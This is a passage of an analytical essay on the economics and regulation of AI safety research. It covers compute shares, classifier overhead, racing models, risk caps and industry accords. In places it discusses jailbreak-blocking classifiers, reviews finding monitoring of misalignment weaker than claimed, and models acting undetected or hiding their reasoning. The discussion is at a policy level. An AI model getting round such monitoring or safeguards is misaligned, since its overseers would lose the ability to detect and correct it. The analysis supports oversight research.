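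The respondents also generally didn't think alignment research was on track to solve the problem. AE Studio took this as support for funding neglected approaches, which it wants to do itself. Still, the two answers together suggest that most of these researchers tolerate spillovers but aren't satisfied with the current mix of research. A more useful survey question would be whether they had ever dropped a project because it would be too slow or expensive, even though they thought it was safer, and what they did instead.

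### How much computing power goes to safety

Spending is a more direct test of what developers will pay for, but companies publish very little about it. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that safety took about 6% of its research compute during one week of that year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses this figure to help set the starting point of an economic model.

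The figure is rough because Anthropic labeled the work on a best-effort basis, and Gan points out that it is hard to tell safety research from capability research. A single week can also be unusual. Suppose safety normally uses 6% of research compute. If a large training run doubles all other research compute for a week, safety's share falls to about 3%, even though safety researchers are using as much compute as before.

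In 2022 Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company, discussed how much developers would spend on alignment. Christiano expected 5–50% of total investment, and Alfour expected 1–5%. At first glance, Anthropic's 6% is just above Alfour's range and near the bottom of Christiano's.

The comparison depends on the denominator, however, because research compute excludes the computing power that serves customers. Gan cites company accounts in which serving paying customers took up at most 27% to 38% of Anthropic's compute spending. If it took up 27% and everything else went to research, safety would get about 4.4% of all compute, which is within Alfour's range. Total investment also includes salaries, buildings and data, and safety research may need more people and less computing power than capability research does. The estimate can't settle who was right, because the forecasts were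 about the industry and it covers one week at a company that has always presented itself as unusually concerned with safety.

The 6% may also leave out much of what safety costs. A classifier that screens customers' messages uses compute meant for customers, and a delayed release costs money without using any compute. On the other hand, some research labeled as safety may mostly improve the product. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of the alignment tax, although it suggests that an extra 1% of research compute for safety would be a substantial increase.

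How much a larger share would help is uncertain too. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns it by studying the models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share $s$, so that learning relative to a 5% share is

$$y(s) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}.$$

Raising the share from 5% to 10% would then increase learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 20% would increase learning by half. Gan chose these numbers for the model and didn't measure them. But if they are roughly right, a small share of compute doesn't necessarily mean a company is neglecting safety. Bengio, Hinton and others called in *Science* in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets, including money as well as compute, to go to safety and ethical use.

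Public pledges are an even less reliable measure than a one-week estimate. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence over four years. The pledge didn't include compute acquired later, so it could be much less than a fifth of what the company used over that period. For example, if OpenAI's existing chips supplied 1 unit of compute a year and its computing power doubled every year, it would use 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units over the four years. The pledge would cover 20% of the 4 units from the existing chips, or about 5% of the total. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work less than a year after making the pledge.

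### A safeguard that became cheap

The cost of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is easier to follow. These separate models screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on a written list of what to allow and forbid.

The first prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. In early 2025 Anthropic described a better version, which reduced the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate for ordinary traffic but increased running costs by 23.7%. That increase is more than twice the performance tax that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

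Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind anyway, in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, and its safety policy required stronger protection in that case. The deployed version may have been cheaper than the one Anthropic had described. By January 2026, Anthropic had a new system that added only about 1% to running costs and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

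Much of the saving came from giving most conversations a quick check instead of a full one. The new system first looks for suspicious patterns in Claude's own internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway, and sends only suspicious conversations to a more expensive classifier. If the quick check costs $c_1$, the full check costs $c_2$, and a share $p$ of conversations needs both, the total extra cost is

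$$c_1 + p\,c_2.$$

For example, if a quick check adds 0.5% and only one conversation in a hundred needs a full check that adds 50%, the two together add 1%.

This history counts against a strict competitiveness requirement. A funder who rejected every method with more than 10% overhead would have rejected the classifiers in early 2025, a year before their overhead fell by a factor of about 24. The history also counts against the claim that developers never accept safety methods with high overhead, although Anthropic could reasonably expect the overhead to fall. The research that reduced it was aimed at making a safeguard more competitive, and did not obviously make Claude more capable.

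But the classifiers are much easier to adopt than a new design would be. They block misuse in a few areas and leave the underlying model as it is. A developer can improve them while still selling the product, and remove them if they cause trouble. Scientist AI would first have to match an agent at some job that customers pay for, and its developers couldn't rely on income from the finished product while they brought the cost down.

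### Delays and commitments that depend on rivals

Developers have also accepted delays. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for more safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then started such a race.

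According to the adoption argument, a developer that waits loses its influence. Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, but in 2024 Delaney and colleagues still counted it among the three leading AI companies. It evidently withstood a single delay of several months. We can't infer from this whether a company could survive a permanent disadvantage, which was Christiano's worry.

A company that keeps a model from the public, whatever its reason, can still use it for its own research. An internal model can even be more capable than the models a company names publicly. Anthropic's risk report covers one called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest named model at the time. By restricting a release, a company gives up sales but may lose little of its technical lead, so the restriction is weak evidence that it would give up capability for safety.

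Companies' written commitments are better evidence of how they think about competition, because several depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework warned that some protections would be much less useful to society unless other developers adopted them too.

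Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar clause. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation. A new version in February 2026 went further, separating what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to stop on its own whenever the required safeguards weren't ready.

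The argument that a company would add only a little risk can fail when several companies use it. Suppose one careless developer creates a 5% chance of catastrophe, and each of five others would add one percentage point by dropping its safeguards. Each of the five can truthfully say that its own contribution is small, but together they would double the risk to 10%. If the five agreed to keep their safeguards, the risk would stay at 5%, even if the careless developer never joined the agreement.

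These clauses don't prove that anyone has abandoned a safeguard because of a rival, but they give safety researchers a practical reason to make safeguards cheaper. A company has little to gain from waiving a safeguard that adds 1% to its running costs. It is much more likely to use such a clause to drop an expensive safeguard, or a design that can't do what a rival's product does.

### Whether the methods in use make AI safe

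Competitive alignment methods justify the research they displace only if they reduce risk as well as win adoption. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. It argued that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting undetected, that severe and general misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the remaining kinds of harm.

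In October, three members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

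The source of the safety matters because capability is the part that changes fastest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires a model to be capable enough (2%), to be misaligned (30%) and to get past the safeguards (30%), where each percentage assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The risk is

$$0.02 \times 0.30 \times 0.30 = 0.18\%.$$

If the next model has a 60% chance of being capable enough and nothing else improves, the risk rises to 5.4%. The alignment training and safeguards are the same in both cases, but the first result alone doesn't show how little they could be relied on.

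METR has since found reason to think that limited capability may not remain a safeguard. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examined the danger that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

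Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. For the November review, Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data. Neither review tested whether RLHF, classifiers or any other method works. The October reviewers' doubts were largely about how well Anthropic could show that its models were aligned, and a model can be aligned even if nobody can prove it.

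In the earlier calculation, method A was worth 1.3 points because it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 points if developers used it. If it lowered the risk by only half a point, its value would be 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5, or −0.05 points, because the harm from the small acceleration it causes would slightly outweigh the benefit. METR's October review makes such a low figure more plausible for the models of July 2026. But a safeguard can't remove much risk from a model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and the same safeguard might reduce risk far more in a stronger model.

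People who disagree about these methods often disagree about how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company, writes that Anthropic looks very good to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches. On that view, the main task is to apply known methods carefully, and a competitiveness requirement does little harm because the methods that pass it are good enough. If the problems are much harder, doing the same work more carefully won't solve them, and having only two papers on safety by design looks like a serious gap.

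## Whether regulation could make slower designs usable

A competitiveness requirement compares a safe system with the best one a rival could build, so it takes the race between developers as given. But rules and agreements can change what rivals build. Suppose a slow, safe design does 60% as much useful work as an ordinary agent. In an unregulated race, its developer falls 40% behind. Now suppose a regulator bans systems above a certain level of risk, including that agent, and the best ordinary agent still allowed does 65% as much work as the banned one. The unchanged slow design is then only about 8% behind.

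How much regulation helps depends on whether the rules specifically reward safer designs and whether anyone adopts such rules in time.

### What models of racing developers predict

Making safety or computing power cheaper doesn't always make a race safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled developers who buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The odds $s$ that it avoids causing a disaster are

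$$s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}, \qquad \text{where } p = B X_p^{\beta}.$$

Here $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the amounts of compute spent on safety and performance, $p$ is performance, and $A$ and $B$ are constants. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast safety and performance improve with compute. The key parameter, $\theta$, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable, so a high $\theta$ means a steep alignment tax.

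Suppose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If $\theta$ is 2, they fall by 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues calculated the best strategies for two identical developers and found that cheaper compute made a disaster more likely whenever $\theta$ was above $\alpha/\beta$. When the alignment tax is that steep, a government could reduce the risk by making compute more expensive for everyone.

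Subsidizing a single developer moderately can also backfire by pushing its rivals to cut corners to keep up, even if the subsidized developer is somewhat more careful than they are. A very large subsidy makes a disaster unlikely in the model, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favored developer can concentrate on safety. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many combinations of inputs but didn't prove them.

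Better safety research can also make developers race harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers on the way from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Each keeps all the commercial benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Racing at full speed, they face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk.

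Developers in the model speed up because speed has become less dangerous. The safety research itself doesn't make AI more capable, so this acceleration wouldn't count as a capability spillover. Critics of competitive safety methods can fairly cite it as an objection, although better safety research still lowers the total risk in every example.

The same model suggests that a common rule is much more effective than one developer's restraint:

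| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| One developer almost stops | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| A common rule delays everyone by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the three together | 0.06% | 6% |

It is hard to imagine any government enforcing the last rule, which would stretch an 18-month period to 69 months. The 12-month version is more realistic but removes much less of the risk. These figures depend on Gan's choice of a 75% starting risk. With a starting risk of 25%, the best common pace lowers it to about 4%.

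Rules could also change what developers stand to gain or lose, without setting their speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows why the danger alone may not restrain them. If a catastrophe would ruin the winner and the loser equally, the harm cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with waiting. Tan proposes making developers liable for the damage they cause and making the winner share the prize.

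Liability could make a slow design the profitable choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would earn 100 units from an ordinary agent with a 5% chance of disaster, or 80 units from a slower system with a 1% chance. The slower system is more profitable if a disaster would cost the developer more than 500 units, because reducing the risk by 4 percentage points then saves more on average than the 20 units of lost earnings. But a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. Tan acknowledges this limit on enforcement but still expects the threat of liability to deter some unsafe deployments.

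### Minimum shares of computing power

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, the research group that Kokotajlo leads, responded with tentative options for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. It starts with a temporary pause, in which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

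A more lasting option is to set minimum shares of compute for different uses. Companies might have to use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The customer minimum matters because, with only a safety minimum, companies could still put much of their compute into racing on capabilities. In Gan's model, developers who must spend 25% on safety put the other 75% into capability research. That result is exaggerated because developers in the model get nothing from serving customers, but real companies could use the same loophole.

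Enforcing a safety minimum is difficult because someone has to decide what counts as safety research. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability, and companies know much more about their own experiments than a regulator does. An experiment on how models reason, for example, might help auditors detect deception and help the company train a better model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan's paper on how one regulated company should divide its compute, assumes that auditors can tell the uses apart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists what auditors would need to observe under several pacing rules, and any rule with a minimum safety share depends on how auditors classify compute.

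The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results, so that auditors don't have to separate safety from capability. Suppose a company spends $10 million of its safety compute on a disguised capability experiment whose result would be worth $30 million as a lead over its rivals. If it has to publish the result, it still pays the $10 million, but its rivals can use the method too and the lead disappears, so it might as well do safety research.

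Publication removes the motive to disguise capability research as safety research, but it doesn't stop safety research from producing capability gains. If an honest safety experiment reveals a better way to train models, every developer learns about it, including those abroad. A company that publishes late also keeps a head start.

Requiring publication could also make safety research less relevant. Companies won't want to test safety methods on their newest models and code if they have to reveal how these work. They might use older or simpler models instead, and the results might not apply to the systems people are worried about. AI Futures Project therefore suggests allowing some exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and letting researchers ask outside auditors for more exceptions. The auditors would see everything and make sure the company published any capability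 gains. The minimum share of compute for safety research would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and rise to 25% once the arrangement worked.

Alternatively, the research could stay private. Auditors would check that the compute was used for safety, estimate how much any capability insights would help the company's best models, and adjust the minimum accordingly. This would keep the research relevant, but it would bring back the judgments that publication was supposed to avoid.

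Requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety would help slower designs mainly at the research stage. A company that must devote a quarter of its compute to safety could use some of that compute to train an experimental Scientist AI without giving up any capability research. It could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits. But the rule wouldn't require the company to use the finished design. With only 5% of its compute left for capability research, the company would have even more reason to choose the most efficient algorithms.

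### A cap on risk

AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits risk directly, if governments could run it competently. Several outside organizations would get the same access to a company as its employees have and estimate the chance that the company would cause an existential catastrophe over the coming period. The company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a limit, such as 1% a month.

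A regulatory cap on assessed risk could make a much less efficient algorithm worth using. Suppose a company's ordinary algorithm carries a 3% monthly risk, while a slower one needs ten times as much compute and carries 0.5%. In an open race, the company would choose the ordinary algorithm. If the cap rules that algorithm out, the slower one only has to compete with other permitted algorithms. Companies would also have a reason to agree on safer algorithms, since each needs to lower its own assessed risk. Similar reasoning applies to expensive monitoring and to avoiding training that might teach a model to hide its reasoning.

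A company would still look for the cheapest way to meet the limit. If monitoring an ordinary agent reduced its risk from 3% to 0.9%, the company would probably do that instead of using the slower algorithm. A limit therefore favors slow designs only if cheaper safeguards can't reduce the risk enough, or if the limit becomes stricter over time.

New designs may also be harder to assess, because outside assessors would have years of evidence about how ordinary language models fail and almost none about a new kind of system. They might reasonably give the new system a higher risk estimate even if it was safer. Assessors would still face the measurement problem behind the steering argument, and they would have to solve it under pressure from companies that want low risk estimates. AI Futures Project also warns that a hostile government could use subjective assessments to punish companies it dislikes,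 and that a cap on near-term risk might not reward long-term alignment research.

The proposed limit is very high by ordinary standards. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.99^{3 \times 18} = 42\%.$$

This roughly matches AI Futures Project's example, in which regulation lowers the risk from 75% to about 40%. But a monthly cap doesn't limit the total, which would reach 60% if regulation stretched the period to 30 months and the companies stayed at the limit throughout. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.6%.

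### Choosing a rule before knowing what works

A government may have to set the share of compute that goes to safety research before anyone knows how productive that research will be. Gan's paper on dividing compute examines how damaging that uncertainty might be. It starts with one company that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research (close to Anthropic's 6% estimate) and 45% for customers.

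The danger in any month depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving:

$$\text{hazard} = (h + k \times \text{speed of progress}) \times e^{-S}.$$

The term $h$ is the danger of using models at the current level, and $k$ is the danger of moving to a stronger level. Both change as models become more capable. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. At the starting shares, safety research adds 0.086 to $S$ each month, so it takes about eight months to halve the hazard. The total hazard over the 18 months is $H$, and the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. Gan sets that chance at 75% if nothing changes.

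The regulator then moves compute into safety research, subject to a limit on how much customers lose. In the main case, they can lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Value rises with the square root of compute, so the customers' share can fall from 45% to 35.2%:

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{35.2}{45}} \approx 11.5\%.$$

The difference goes to safety research, which rises to 14.8%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%, or to 51% if the company does more of the safety research early, when it can protect against more of the danger still to come. Capability research continues at its original pace in both cases.

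Gan represents uncertainty with 13 possible "technologies", or sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In some, for example, safety research is only a quarter as productive, or half of what people learn stops applying to stronger models. The regulator must choose one fixed split that respects the limits under all 13. Gan compares the result with the best split the regulator could have chosen if it had known the technology.

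In the ten technologies without capability spillover, the fixed rule's chance of catastrophe is at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the informed choice's. This holds for all three limits on lost services that Gan tested. The gap is small because, without spillover, the regulator knows in advance how much service customers will lose under each split. Safety productivity changes how much risk a split removes, but it hardly changes which split within the limit is best.

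Gan models spillover by assuming that every five units of safety compute advance capability as much as one unit of capability research. This raises the worst shortfall in the main case to 5.90 points. Customers get better models sooner, so they lose less than the regulator expected. An informed regulator would have used that slack to increase safety.

In the model, this shortfall is mostly a missed opportunity to reduce risk, because the spillover itself adds little. Under the same fixed rule, adding spillover to the baseline technology raises the chance of catastrophe from 58.1% to 58.7%. An informed regulator could have lowered it to 53.2%. Capability research already uses half the compute, so the extra safety work speeds it up by less than 2%.

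Spillovers would matter more under AI Futures Project's minimum shares. The group assumes that the 25% of compute for safety would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, the same one-fifth ratio that Gan uses. Since only 5% would be allocated to capability research, the spillover would double the effective amount. With Gan's square-root relationship between compute and speed, progress would be about 41% faster than with the allocated 5% alone. Governments therefore need to know more about spillovers from safety research when they limit capability research more strictly.

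All these results depend on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from AI Futures Project's illustrative example, and Gan chose the compute shares, the returns to safety research and the 13 technologies. The model has perfect enforcement and no rival that responds to the rule. A fixed rule can also fail badly even when it is nearly the best available. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as expected, the fixed rule matches the informed choice exactly, but the chance of catastrophe is 97%.

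The model also leaves out the choice between designs. It treats safety as knowledge that accumulates with compute, so it can't show whether the extra 10% should go to low-overhead additions to existing models or to a design like Scientist AI.

### Public money for costly designs

Governments could pay for slow designs before any rule makes them profitable, but LawZero will get at most C$300 million from Canada and Germany, far less than a full-scale Scientist AI would cost.

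Requiring companies to contribute could raise much more. Gan cites accounts in which Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Five percent of that would be $278 million, more than the total Canada and Germany promised LawZero, and 25% would be about $1.4 billion. Companies would presumably keep most of this for their own safety research, which might consist mainly of cheap additions to existing models. A government that wanted slower designs would have to reserve part of the money for them.

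In 2025, the economist Charles Jones raised another possibility, a tax on AI chips. In Jensen and colleagues' model, if the alignment tax is steep, a chip tax could make the race less dangerous by raising the price of compute, and its revenue could pay for research that no company would fund. If the alignment tax is shallow, more expensive compute would make the race more dangerous, and the research would have to make up for that.

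Under the model, governments also have a reason to be careful about whom they fund. General support for a racing developer can provoke its rivals, since the developer can use cheap compute to improve performance as well as safety. A grant to a group that isn't racing, for a design that isn't yet competitive, is less likely to provoke them, but it could still produce a capability gain that others copy.

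Current policy advice emphasizes measuring and enforcing safety more than building new designs. IFP, a US think tank, made 23 recommendations in 2026 for managing automated AI research. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center, and prizes and research programs for technology that verifies how companies use their computers. Researchers would still have to develop a slow design, but verification would help it get adopted, because a company will only accept a rule that slows it down if it can trust that its rivals are following the rule too.

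### Foreign rivals

A national rule doesn't bind developers in other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners, but that stopping them is much harder across borders. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind.

AI Futures Project estimates that US companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies rely partly on American models and algorithms. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. Slowing down might lengthen the lead if companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

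A year isn't long for a slow design, however. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a tenfold loss of efficiency takes about 20 months of growth to make up. A company that switched completely to an algorithm that inefficient could use up more than the whole American lead. It might use the algorithm only for the most dangerous work, such as supervising AI that does research, and keep ordinary models for everything else.

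An agreement between the United States and China could provide years instead of months. AI Futures Project has published a plan for one, *AI 2040: Plan A*. A columnist at Semafor was sympathetic but thought it "reads a bit like a fairy tale", because world leaders so rarely set aside politics and personal interest. Critch's worry about unused computing power would also apply, especially if the agreement collapsed.

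### Agreements between companies

Companies could try to slow down together without a law, but competitors who coordinate may face antitrust claims. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

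The suit's allegations are unproven, but it could discourage companies from even discussing a shared standard. Gan notes that US Department of Justice guidance treats some joint research and standard-setting more leniently than agreements on prices or output, judging each case by its effects. A shared safety test may therefore be easier to defend than a shared limit on capability research. A law that set the same minimum standard for everyone would avoid much of the problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree with one another.

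The main agreement so far doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms partly as "police yourselves". The accord has no penalties and sets no amount of compute for safety research.

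Signing the accord gives a company no added reason to use a slow design. In Gan's racing model, the accord leaves each developer's gain from speeding up essentially unchanged, and a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last because every signatory would gain by breaking it. Still, the accord asks each company to have an independent outside auditor. Rules setting minimum compute shares or risk caps would also need auditors, so the accord could make them easier to introduce later.

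### Research before rules

These obstacles make strict rules uncertain, which is a reason for funders to discount slow designs. The reply is that the research has to come before the rules, because a regulator can't require a safer design that nobody has built. If the only choices are today's methods and a complete pause, a government under pressure may write a rule that today's methods can meet.

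AI Futures Project recommends testing its proposals now, starting with a requirement that at least 5% to 20% of compute go to safety, because the details of publication will take time to work out. The group's median estimates of when AI will fully automate coding range from 2027 to 2030. IFP is less certain about the danger but also favors preparation. It worries that a frightened public would otherwise demand poorly reasoned measures, such as a broad ban on new data centers.

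The earlier comparison between a cheap method and a slow one gives a rough idea of what preparation is worth. The slow method was the better investment if its chance of use was above 6.5%. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a strict rule, a 60% chance that developers would respond by using the slow design instead of adding safeguards to existing models, and a 50% chance that the design is ready by then. The chance of use is

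$$0.25 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 = 7.5\%.$$

That is just enough to justify funding work on the design. If researchers wait for the rule before they start, and the rule gives them only a year, the chance that the design is ready might be 5%, and the chance that it is used would then fall below 1%.

These numbers are invented, and small changes to them would reverse the first result. The calculation also uses a fixed chance of a rule, although a working demonstration might raise that chance. A government would probably find it easier to ban a dangerous kind of AI if companies already had a safer one to sell.
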